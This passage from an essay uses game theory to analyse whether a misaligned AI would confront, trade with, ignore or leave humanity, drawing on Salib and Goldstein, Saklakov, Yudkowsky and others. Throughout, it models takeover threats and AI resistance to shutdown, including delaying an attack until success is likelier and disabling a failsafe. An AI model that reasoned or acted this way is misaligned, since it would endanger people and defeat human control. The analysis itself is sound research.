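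Each row changes only one or two assumptions from the first, and the best move changes three times. So the model doesn't support a general prediction of confrontation unless we have some idea of the real values.

An AI that doesn't confront people today may still do so later. Saklakov shows that if confrontation has a fixed cost and is certain to succeed, an AI should confront people immediately or never. Saklakov notes in a footnote that this could change if waiting raised the chance of success or lowered the cost. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of success now but will have a 95% chance in 20 steps. Waiting and then confronting people is worth about 66*r*, compared with 49.3*r* for confronting them now and 50.25*r* for never confronting them, so the AI does best by delaying its attack.

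In Saklakov's second model, people can respond to the AI. They either trust it or strike first, while it either cooperates or fights. If people know the AI would gain by fighting, they strike first, and no peaceful arrangement is stable. Here too, people have only two moves, so they can't lower the risk of shutdown or make confrontation harder, although Saklakov recommends measures of both kinds elsewhere in the paper.

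By default, people probably wouldn't lower the risk of shutdown for an AI they believed to be misaligned. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI companies have strong reasons to switch off or reprogram even a partly misaligned system, because one that shares 80% of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%. The company benefits from the replacement, while everyone else bears most of the risk that the AI fights back.

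### The state of nature

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, model people and a misaligned AI as two players who choose at the same time whether to attack or ignore each other. They call the situation a "state of nature" because current law gives AI systems no rights or duties. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People ignore |
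|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, which makes it the AI's dominant move. The payoffs are symmetrical, so attacking is also the dominant move for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1000 each, although they would have got 3000 each if neither had attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of rational choices that leave both players worse off.

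Mutual attack is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. The exact payoffs don't matter as long as their order stays the same. That order reflects the assumptions that a successful attacker gains resources, attacks destroy some of what there is to gain, attacking is better than having to defend, and a two-sided war destroys more than a one-sided attack.

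In this game, an "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, while an attack by the AI includes any strategy that might stop people from pursuing their goals. But Salib and Goldstein also treat every attack as an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, since a limited attack would leave an opponent able to strike back. For example, an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face a much larger coalition of people. This argument is reasonable for killing, but less convincing for an AI that quietly edits its own training data or copies itself to another server. The game has no separate move for such limited resistance.

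The model covers AI systems of moderate power, which might either win or lose a war against people. Salib and Goldstein say that others could model the same situation as a game of assurance or chicken. Small changes to their table produce either game.

- **Assurance:** if a one-sided attack pays 2500 instead of 5000, each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. Mutual attack and mutual ignoring are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on trust.
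- **Chicken:** if mutual attack pays −1000 instead of 1000, a side that expects an attack does better to give in. Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, the two equilibria are that the AI attacks and people give in, or the reverse.

The chicken version best fits the phrase "conquer or be shut down", because one side wins in each of its two equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma version predicts a destructive war.

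One argument for the assurance version comes from *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft forum post that extends the Salib–Goldstein game. If the AI depends on people to maintain its data centres and mine its raw materials, the post puts its payoff at 3000 for a successful attack and 4000 for coexistence, which makes peace one of two equilibria. If the AI is less dependent, the payoffs become 4000 and 3500, and it attacks whatever people do. These payoffs are guesses, as are Salib and Goldstein's.

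Salib and Goldstein say they use the prisoner's dilemma because it applies to many kinds of conflict and is the hardest of these games to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test of a legal reform, since a reform that works there should work in easier cases. But the difficulty is not evidence that people and AI systems will be in that game.

### Adding a move to leave

The original game would have to count leaving as "ignore", because an AI that leaves is not attacking anyone. But an AI that ignores people stays where they can reach it, so it gets 0 if they attack. A separate "leave" move puts the AI out of their reach.

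Suppose the AI gets a payoff of 2000 if it leaves, whatever people do. People then get 4000 if they ignore it and 3500 if they waste effort attacking it.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |
| AI leaves | 2000, 3500 | 2000, 4000 |

Mutual attack is no longer an equilibrium, because an AI that expects an attack gets 2000 by leaving and only 1000 by fighting. The same is true whenever leaving gives the AI more than 1000 against an attacker. At exactly 1000, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because the AI gains nothing by switching.

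Conflict can still occur. If people expect the AI to leave, their best move is to ignore it. But if the AI expects to be ignored, its best move is to attack and get the 5000. People would then want to attack, which would make the AI want to leave again. No fixed pair of moves is therefore stable, and in the only equilibrium both sides choose at random. People attack three quarters of the time, while the AI attacks a third of the time and otherwise leaves, so both sides attack in a quarter of cases. Leaving would be the AI's best move in every case only if it also gave the AI more than 5000 when people ignored it.

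The result also depends on people's payoffs. If people lost nothing by attacking an AI that had left, there would be a stable outcome in which the AI leaves, people remain hostile, and the AI is neither in charge nor shut down.

Game theorists have studied similar games for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an "optional" version, in which either player can opt out and both then receive a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Both players opting out is an equilibrium in this version, while mutual defection and mutual cooperation are not. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) finds the same pattern in a large population whose members meet at random and play once, where the only stable state is for everybody to exit. When players meet repeatedly or have reputations, however, the exit option helps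 to eliminate defection, even if the payoff for exiting is very small. These results are only suggestive, because an AI and humanity are not a large population of players, but they are a reason not to assume that an AI that could leave would cooperate.

The same threshold applies to other added moves. *From Conflict to Coexistence* describes a game between a state and an AI in which each has a third option. The AI can entrench itself in the state's institutions, and the state can manage the AI's integration through shared governance and guaranteed computing power. If both sides choose their new moves, each gets 4800. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, although the post calls the 4800 outcome the only one in which neither side randomizes. If both sides attack, each gets 500, and neither gains by switching to its new move, which would also get it 500. This equilibrium is fragile, because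 it would disappear if either new move yielded even slightly more than 500 against an attacker.

### When two moves may be enough

A defender of a two-move model can accept this arithmetic and reply that the extra moves don't matter in practice, because they may be unavailable, the two sides may not trust each other enough to use them, or they may work only for a while.

Having options besides conquest and shutdown matters least when an AI is very powerful. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option, in which it seeks power against its developers' wishes, with its best alternative. The comparison depends on its chance of success, how much it wants the power, how bad failure would be, how it feels about what it would have to do along the way, and how satisfied it would be without going rogue. But if it can take over very easily by many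 routes, failure hardly matters, and it can probably find a route it is willing to take. It will then go rogue if it prefers ruling the world to its best alternative. In the earlier illustration, leaving beats confronting people because the AI would lose 20*r* by confronting them. If that loss fell below about 15*r*, the AI would confront people even though it could leave safely.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage, especially if progress were very fast, but doesn't think it is obvious. Other AI systems that are only slightly weaker would already exist, and some of them would be helping people guard against it.

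A defender could also argue that the alternatives are worth almost nothing to the AI. A reader commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guesses that an AI would value its best benign alternative at "very close to zero", because its values would have almost no overlap with ours and people couldn't make believable promises to share resources with it. If staying is worth nothing and confronting reduces the AI's payoff by 20*r*, a 21% chance of success makes confrontation worthwhile. This is a serious objection to alternatives that depend on human promises, but a weaker one to leaving, since an AI whose values are nothing like ours could still want to pursue them somewhere else.

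Distrust can undo an agreement even when both sides would benefit from it. Salib and Goldstein consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or needlessly switched off. This creates an equilibrium in which the AI obeys people who exploit its work, with payoffs of 1500 for the AI and 3500 for people, and nobody is conquered or switched off. The equilibrium exists only for some payoffs, because people have to give up more than 1000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. If a one-sided attack had been worth only 3999 to people, giving up that much would leave them with less than the 3000 they get by ignoring the AI. The promise to respect the right is also hard to believe, because everything people give the AI comes out of their own share. If the AI expects them to break the promise later, both sides go back to attacking. Salib and Goldstein prefer rights to make contracts and own property,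 which they think would be more credible because both sides gain from trade.

The amount of trust needed depends partly on the AI's attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes a misaligned AI that people will modify or shut down if it pursues its goals openly, so rebellion is currently its only hope of achieving much. If it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. An AI that cared much less about each additional dollar would accept a modest payment, as long as it thought payment was more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought accepts that this wouldn't restrain an AI that was almost certain to win.

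Some options are available only for a time. *From Conflict to Coexistence* also models an AI and the company that built it. At first the AI needs the company's computers and engineers, so its payoff is 1500 from a successful attack and 4000 from coexistence. Once it can support itself, its payoff from an attack rises to 5000, and mutual attack becomes the only equilibrium again. People who expect the AI to become stronger than they are may also prefer to attack while they can still win.

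A two-move model is therefore a reasonable simplification for an AI that can win with almost no risk, or for one that has nowhere to go and no reason to believe any offer. It is much harder to defend for the cases in between, which are the ones Salib and Goldstein set out to describe. Neither model addresses whether an AI could physically leave.

### Checking the moves in any model

Adding every move one can think of would make a model useless, so the aim is to find the moves that could change its result. Five checks usually find them:

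1. **Split any move that covers very different actions.** An AI might fight to prevent its destruction but not its retraining, for example.
2. **Look for missing moves on both sides.** People, for example, might store a model instead of deleting it.
3. **Work out what a new move pays against every reply.** A move that pays well only when the other side is peaceful, as ignoring does in the original game, can't rule out mutual attack.
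4. **Find the value at which the prediction changes.** In the examples above, this is a 71% chance of success, a 0.27% risk of shutdown, or a payoff of 1000 for leaving under attack. The argument can then be about which side of that value the real world is on.
5. **Run the model for longer.** Let the AI grow stronger and let people change their minds, then see whether the new move is still available and still the best choice.

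Authors most often leave out the fourth check. Saklakov does part of it by calculating the highest cost at which an AI would still confront people, but doesn't calculate the lowest chance of success at which it would do so, because the model fixes that chance at 100%.

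## Whether people and a misaligned AI could live by trade

An AI that wants more computing power can try to buy it rather than seize it. If a misaligned AI wants something that people have and can offer something in return, the two sides might get along for the same reasons that rival companies do. Trade belongs on the list of outcomes if such an arrangement could begin and last.

### Why a bargain usually beats a war

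Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so for almost any war there is some way of dividing the prize that both sides would have preferred. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which people and AI systems compete for resources, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20% of everything. Each side would get, on average, half of the remaining 80%, or 40% of the original total. Any split that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war.

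A deal is possible even when the odds are uneven. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning the same war, it could expect 76% of the total by fighting, and people could expect 4%. Both would still prefer a deal that gave people between 4% and 24%. The amount to bargain over always equals the amount the war would destroy, here 20%, so even a very weak party can hope for a deal, though probably a poor one. This arithmetic assumes that both sides care only about their average share.

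Wars happen anyway, and the bargaining theory of war gives two main reasons why rational opponents might fight. One is private information. Suppose the AI knows it has an 80% chance of winning, but people think the odds are even. The AI won't accept less than 64%, and people won't offer more than 60%, so they can't agree. The AI could tell people how strong it is, but a weaker AI would make the same claim to get better terms. Proving its strength might also weaken the AI, since revealing a flaw in a military network would prompt people to repair it.

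The other reason is that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the odds are even today, but the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. People can expect 40% if they fight now. Next year the AI could expect 72% from fighting, so it would leave them at most 28%. Unless something can hold the AI to a more generous promise, people do better to attack at once. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

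Some disputes seem to be over something that can't be divided, such as control of the only off-switch. Powell (2006) argues that these are really commitment problems. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war and none of the destruction, if each trusted the other to accept the result.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies this theory to AI with broadly human capabilities and argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely. People have trouble measuring what an AI can do and interpreting how it works, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An AI's capabilities may also jump suddenly, which makes promises about the future hard to believe. People and AI systems may also lack focal points, the obvious stopping places that help enemies limit a war. Armies have sometimes stopped at a river without a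 formal agreement, but an AI might not find the same limit obvious.

### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

People and an AI can't solve the commitment problem by signing a contract not to destroy each other, because no court could punish the winner of a war. But a court could enforce an agreement to exchange a vaccine design for some computing time. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose a great many small bargains instead of one enormous one. They would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people who damage them or their property, all of which corporations already have. Without property rights, anyone could confiscate what an AI had earned, and if it couldn't sue, people could dictate terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

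Penalties alone would not have the same effect. An AI that expects people to shut it down whatever it does has nothing to lose by breaking the law. A right not to be deleted would give it something to lose, but in Salib and Goldstein's model the resulting peace lasts only as long as people exploit the AI. If people left it alone instead, its payoff would be 3000 for obeying and 5000 for attacking.

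Contracts change the payoffs in a different way. In the model, each trade gives both sides 3, compared with 1 if they don't trade. A one-sided attack still brings the attacker 5000, as in the state-of-nature game, but it ends the relationship, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5001. The payoffs then look like this, with the AI's first:

| | People attack | People trade |
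|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5000 | More than 5000 each |

This is an assurance game, so war is still an equilibrium, and each side needs some confidence that the other will trade. If they expect to make 2,000 trades, worth 6000 in total to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to trade too. If they expect to make 5,000 trades, a chance of just over 1 in 11 is enough.

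The figure of 1,667 ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for it would generally just mean more trades, but that is true only if the traders are very patient. If the discount factor per trade is *γ*, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − *γ*), which is more than 5000 only if *γ* is above 0.9994. At 0.99, the whole series is worth 300. A constant risk that the arrangement will collapse has the same effect as impatience, so peace depends on trade being frequent or valuable. If the two sides trade once a day, the risk has to stay below about 20% a year, and if they trade once a year, it has to stay below 0.06%.

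The model also fixes the attacker's prize at 5000 while letting the gains from trade grow without limit. A real victor could use what it seized to produce more. If an AI could do everything people do for it more cheaply, its gains from conquest would keep growing too, and the gains from trade might never match them.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. All this evidence comes from trade between people, who could not cheaply replace each other with machines.

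Like the state-of-nature game, the argument applies to AI systems of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein describe these systems as roughly human-level, give or take a wide margin, and think some superintelligent systems might also qualify. Weaker systems pose little threat with or without rights. If the first candidates for rights could defeat humanity without any loss to themselves and had no use for trade, Salib and Goldstein conclude that humanity would die whether or not it granted them rights.

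A moderately powerful AI could use its earnings to become that strong. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk because, in their model, withholding rights leads to war anyway. They would grant the rights on the condition that AI systems follow certain rules, such as not improving their own capabilities without human oversight. A system that broke the rules could lose its money or its permission to trade. They also advise against giving AI systems rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying.

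### Comparative advantage

Once people have sold the AI whatever resources it wants, further trade depends on the value of their labour. Their labour could still have value even if the AI were better at every job, because people would have a comparative advantage in any task where they gave up less than the AI would by doing it.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person and an AI can both make hamburgers and cat videos:

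| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI makes both hamburgers and videos far more efficiently than the person. But the AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses to make one video, while the person could make only one. Suppose the person trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20, so both gain.

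However, the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used to make one. Trading saves the AI 10 joules, while taking the person's energy would gain it 10,000. If the AI loses nothing by taking the energy, it gains a thousand times as much as it would by trading.

The example also shows why gains from trade don't guarantee a wage that people can live on. The AI can make a video for 20 joules, so it would never give more than that in exchange for one. A person who had to buy energy from the AI would use 10,000 joules to make each video and get back at most 20. The person in the example can trade only because they have their own supply of energy.

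*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more optimistic. It argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so a growing AI workforce would make them more productive, and that people would control the wealth AI creates. A commenter objects that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that it will pay enough for food. People could live on their wealth instead of their wages, which would answer the objection, but only if a misaligned AI respected their ownership.

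Eliezer Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts the economics of trade but disputes its application to people and a misaligned AI. In his example, two countries make hotdogs and buns, and trade cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 hours to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. After cars arrived, people sent horses to the glue factory because it was no longer always profitable to pay for their hay. Similarly, Europeans who reached the Americas could gain more by taking land than by trading with the people who lived there.

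Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit and argue that the value of human labour to an AI depends on what the AI is short of. Since an AI can copy itself, its main constraint is more likely to be chips or energy than time. People need energy to live but not AI chips, so an AI that is short of chips has more reason to hire them than one that is short of energy.

Suppose an AI needs someone to maintain its servers. The figures here are invented, and the person's energy includes everything they need to live on while they do the job:

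| Who does the job | Chip time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, using robots | 10 hours | 5 kWh |
| A person | None | 20 kWh |

If energy is plentiful, a kilowatt-hour might be worth only a tenth of an hour of chip time to the AI. Using robots for a job then takes resources worth 10.5 chip-hours, and hiring a person takes resources worth 2. If energy becomes so scarce that a kilowatt-hour is worth a full chip-hour, those figures rise to 15 for robots and 20 for the person. The person loses the job once a kilowatt-hour is worth more than two thirds of a chip-hour, even though their skills haven't changed.

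Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and make energy plentiful again. But it might also design better robots. Even with cheap energy, the person in this example loses the job once the robots need less than 1.5 hours of chip time. So comparative advantage can support trade with an AI far more capable than people, but it doesn't guarantee that trade will continue as the AI's technology improves.

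### Why we don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes or carrying glue into small cracks. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if the food were sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. On this view, we don't hire ants because we can't get them to understand what we want or that we would pay.

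An AI would be able to talk to us, and we wouldn't need to understand all its ideas to trade with it, because some useful agreements are very simple. If ants could understand "go over there and we won't kill you", they would survive and we wouldn't have to spend effort killing them.

Grace concedes that while ants can do things people can't, AI systems will probably be able to do everything people can at some point. We might then be less useful to an AI than ants would be to us if they could talk. Grace thinks this may happen some time after AI becomes very powerful, leaving people with a range of niche uses until then.

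Critics of the ant argument have pointed to animals we can communicate with. People train dogs and horses, but they also own them, breed them to be more useful and kill those that cause trouble. Their ability to follow instructions has made these animals valuable without giving them much power to bargain.

Yudkowsky's objection about upkeep also applies here. Ants would be worth hiring partly because we can't cheaply build machines that do what they do. An AI deciding whether to hire people would compare them with the best machines it could build, which wouldn't need food or have reasons to sabotage its work. People need no skill to be paid to move out of the way, so that kind of deal could last longer. But the AI would pay no more than the cost of removing them by force, which falls as the AI becomes stronger.

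### Could an all-powerful AI gain by restraint?

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that an AI might limit what it takes from people even if they couldn't punish it. The paper considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants resources for a goal such as making paperclips. If several such AIs compete for what people produce, people can move away from the ones that take the most, so each has a reason to take less. If a single AI rules and people can't leave, a patient AI still takes only part of their output, much as a dictator who expects to stay in power has a reason not to ruin the country.

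Even an AI with no long-term interest in people can't steal goods they haven't made yet. If people threaten to produce only enough to survive, the AI may have to pay them in advance, which Thompson calls trading on credit. The worst outcome then requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is short-sighted.

Patience can keep an AI ruler from seizing everything. Suppose, for illustration, that people produce 100 units a year, and production stops for good if the AI takes everything. If the AI takes half each year and its yearly discount factor is 0.9, the total is worth 500 units to it today. Seizing everything in the first year is worth only 100. Taking half each year is better for the AI whenever its discount factor is above 0.5.

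Suppose the AI could replace people with machines that use the same land and energy and earn it 80 units a year after all costs. Replacing people would be worth 800 units, so the same patient AI would do it. Patience protects people only if the AI gets more from their work than it could from the resources that keep them alive. A ruler that takes half of what people make is no longer just trading with them, even if it leaves them reasonably well off.

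### Making an offer believable

Proposals for deals with AI systems try to reduce how much trust each side needs. Salib and Goldstein favour granting rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People could force such systems to work for nothing, so granting them rights would mean giving up that free work, which would be more convincing than a promise. It would also give both sides a history of kept agreements before a war became possible. The danger is that people might find it hard to withdraw the rights later, although Salib and Goldstein think a serious attack by an AI would quickly make people willing to do so.

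Another approach is to increase what the AI would lose in a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy 5% of what it wants. It can expect 85.5% from fighting, so people could keep at most 14.5% in a deal. If the system raised that loss to 25%, the AI could expect only 67.5%, and people could keep up to 32.5%. The AI would have a strong reason to disable the system before attacking, so the threat works only if the AI can't disable it.

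Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, to make it harder for either side to misjudge its chances, and capping improvements, to limit sudden shifts in power. Designing AI systems to resemble people could make it easier to find shared focal points. Goldstein also proposes letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. In their joint article, Goldstein and Salib are more cautious and make no strong prediction about whether AI systems should have political rights. They note that foreign companies can hold property and enforce contracts without being able to vote.

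If the AI delivers its side of a trade first, people need to trust it less. They can inspect a medical discovery before they hand over computing time, so the AI bears the risk that they won't hand it over. But the order of exchange doesn't protect people from an AI that later becomes strong enough to take the computers.

### When trade turns into dependence or conquest

The most that people can keep in a bargain over disputed resources is the share that leaves the AI indifferent between peace and war. The AI would value that share at what it expects to lose in a war through defeat and destruction, plus what it gains from continuing to trade with people.

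For example, if a war would destroy 20% of the resources and the AI has a 50% chance of winning, it can expect 40 from fighting. If trade is worth another 10 to it, it would accept as little as 30 of the resources and leave people 70. The table shows what happens as the AI becomes stronger, using invented figures:

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed by war | AI's gain from trade | Most that people could keep |
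|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10 | 70 |
| 75% | 20% | 10 | 50 |
| 95% | 5% | 10 | About 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 10 | About 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.2 |

These are upper limits, and a skilled negotiator would probably leave people with less. In the first two rows, people could turn down a bad offer and still have a reasonable chance in a war. Trade is clearly a separate outcome in those rows because each side can refuse.

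In the fourth row, the AI is almost certain to win, and people keep a substantial share only because it wants their work. They may live well, and the AI may still call its payments wages, but they are dependent on it because they couldn't hold out for better terms if it cut their pay. The third row is an intermediate case. People still have some ability to resist, but half of what they could keep comes from the AI's need for them.

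If people need 5 units to stay alive, the last row is below subsistence. A misaligned AI with no other reason to spare them would then do better by taking what they have. The AI is no stronger in this row than in the one above it, so the difference between dependence and conquest comes from how much it needs people. Trade stops being a separate outcome when the AI can win a war with little risk or loss. Dependence becomes conquest when human labour is worth less to the AI than what it takes to keep people alive.

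A deal that suits both sides today can fail well before it stops suiting them if they can foresee when that will happen. Salib and Goldstein note that repeated trade supports peace only if there is no fixed number of rounds. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack at that point. Knowing this, each would prefer to attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier trade, back to the first. A published date for an AI's next big upgrade could have a similar effect. It helps if nobody knows when the balance of power will shift, but the risk of a shift still makes future trade worth less.

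Salib and Goldstein think people might keep pace with AI systems by limiting how much the systems can improve themselves, investing in defence, and using AI-designed technology to enhance their own abilities. If these measures left a constant 5% chance each year of the AI outgrowing its trade with people, that trade would probably last a decade but almost certainly not a century. A ten-year forecast would then need to list trade as a separate outcome, but a much longer forecast could include it only if something, such as an enforceable limit on AI capabilities, kept lowering the yearly risk.

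## Whether a misaligned AI would ignore people or leave

Trade requires each side to want something from the other. An AI that wanted nothing from people would have no reason to trade with them, but it might not attack them either. It could ignore people and pursue its own goals on Earth, or it could leave Earth. Short takeover arguments usually omit both outcomes, and people who add them sometimes assume that either would be safe.

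### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

The law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that a misaligned AI probably wouldn't destroy or subjugate people. Powerful agents with conflicting goals, on this view, usually settle into one of three patterns:

- Mutualism: both sides benefit. People could wipe out bees but have a strong reason to keep them alive, because bees pollinate crops.
- Avoidance: each side stays out of the other's way. Jellyfish and people can hurt each other, but it is easier for a swimmer to move than to fight a war against jellyfish.
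- Indifference: one side pays the other no attention, as with people and plankton.

Brennan-Marquez imagines learned bees in 10,000 BC warning that humans would one day be powerful enough to destroy them. The bees would have been right about the risk but would have overrated it, because they hadn't considered that humans would want them for pollination. People who estimate AI risk may be making a similar mistake if they ask only whether a misaligned AI will exist and whether anyone could stop it, and not what it would do with its power. This is a valid criticism of estimates that leave out possible outcomes.

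Brennan-Marquez also argues that catastrophe is unlikely. An AI capable of destroying people would be better at avoiding them and cooperating with them too. If people invented a weapon that could kill whole schools of jellyfish, the same technology might let a diver deal with one jellyfish at a time, and nobody would need to exterminate the rest. Greater capability makes every option easier, so Brennan-Marquez sees no reason for it to favour destruction and expects AI to follow the pattern in nature, where catastrophe is rare.

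### Problems with counting species

Whether catastrophe is rare depends on which relationships one counts. Brennan-Marquez points out that people ignore or avoid a great many species in the sea, but most of these live where people want very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 species. People want nothing from the places where 990 of them live, and all of those survive. The other 10 live on land that people want to farm, and 6 of them die out. The extinction rate is 0.6% overall but 60% where interests conflict. Adding a million species of plankton would lower only the overall rate. The rate where interests conflict is the better guide to an AI that starts on Earth and runs on electricity that people also use.

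A count of living species also leaves out those that people have already driven to extinction, and it includes some that are on their way there. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of chimpanzees in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people try to protect them and almost nobody wants to harm them. But people also want the land and wood in the places where chimpanzees live.

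Grace points out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them, which seems to support Brennan-Marquez. The comparison is good evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. But elephants don't build farms or power stations, and people endanger other species largely through what they build.

People kill huge numbers of mosquitoes, but Brennan-Marquez counts this as avoidance because mosquitoes as a class survive. By the same standard, an AI could kill billions of people without causing a catastrophe. Brennan-Marquez also suggests that an AI might domesticate people, and that this needn't be bad, since Bengal cats no longer have to search for food. Cappelen and colleagues would call this an existential catastrophe if the people could no longer make meaningful choices.

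The argument about capability has a different weakness. Even if greater capability makes destroying people and avoiding them cheaper by the same proportion, it doesn't change what the AI would gain by destroying them, such as their resources and an end to any threat they pose. The figures below are invented:

| | Weaker AI | AI ten times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of destroying people | 100 | 10 |
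| Cost of avoiding people | 20 | 2 |
| Gain from destroying people | 10 | 10 |
| Net value of destroying people | −90 | 0 |
| Net value of avoiding people | −20 | −2 |

The weaker AI does better by avoiding people, and the stronger one by destroying them. Destroying people becomes the better option when the AI is eight times as capable as the weaker one. It never does if the AI gains nothing from their destruction, for example because it values having them around at least as much as it values their resources. The main question is therefore what an AI would gain or lose if people disappeared, and relations between animals provide little evidence about that.

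### Indifference can kill

Brennan-Marquez concedes that people have harmed many rainforest species without meaning to, and that an indifferent AI could do the same to us. Indifference is a motive, while being left alone is an outcome, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. What happens to people depends on the AI's goals and on how much it builds to achieve them:

| What an indifferent AI does | Effect on people |
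|---|---|
| Masters the game of Go on the computers it already has | None, and they might not notice |
| Keeps adding data centres and power stations | It crowds them out of land, water and energy |
| Reshapes Earth into a perfect sphere for an experiment | They die |

The first and third goals are Brennan-Marquez's examples. The second may be the most realistic. An AI could move from the first row to the second just by growing. Suppose an AI industry runs on one gigawatt of nuclear power and doubles in size every year. After about 21 years, its waste heat would warm the planet almost as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After about 27 years, it would use as much power as sunlight delivers to Earth.

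Soares, MIRI's president, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that abundant resources elsewhere don't protect people. An indifferent AI can take the energy in Earth's plants and animals as well as the Sun's, as long as collecting the energy in living things uses less energy than it yields.

An AI could also leave people alone without being indifferent to them. In Bales's example, AI systems spread across the Milky Way but spare Earth.

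### How an AI might leave

Leaving Earth seems attractive for an AI because almost everything it could want is more plentiful elsewhere. Earth has about 0.0003% of the solar system's mass and receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a forum post, predicts that superintelligent AI systems would move to orbit or the asteroids and have little more to do with people. It compares fighting people for Earth's resources to fighting over one grain of sand on a beach. In its scenario, the human economy would return to work such as farming, care and crafts, and later generations might feel as though superintelligence had never happened.

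Part of the argument is that such systems would want exotic resources that people have no use for, which the post gives joke names such as "hyperwaffles". But any computation needs energy and matter, which people also need.

To leave, an AI would first have to escape its developers' control or get their permission. It would then need factories, rockets and a base in space that could make its own chips, power equipment and spare parts, since otherwise it would still depend on Earth. Reproducing the chip industry, which on Earth relies on thousands of specialised suppliers, would be much harder than supplying the energy for launch. Lifting 100,000 tonnes out of Earth's gravity takes at least 1.7 terawatt-hours, about what a large nuclear reactor produces in ten weeks, although rockets use many times the minimum.

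In some of the earlier calculations, leaving was the AI's best move, but those calculations assumed it could already leave. While it prepares, it depends on Earth and people can still interfere. One reader of the separation post asks why people would survive this period, since the AI might block the sunlight for a year or ten to gain computing power and use that power to work out how to manage without Earth. The post's author agrees that the transition would be extremely dangerous, and accepts that separation would fail if the AI ran short of resources early on or needed something found only where people live.

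### Three reasons an AI might not leave people in peace

In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the AI would start on Earth, with oceans to cool its computers and rock and metal to turn into space probes. Sparing Earth would slow it down while distant galaxies keep moving out of reach.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI by more like a month than a year. He puts the extra resources it could get by killing people at between a billionth and a trillionth of its total. The loss from a month's delay depends on how patient the AI is. An AI that cared equally about each of the next ten billion years would lose about one part in 120 billion, while an AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.9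 would lose nearly 1%. An AI fighting a rival AI could lose far more, because a lead of a few days might decide which of them got most of the resources.

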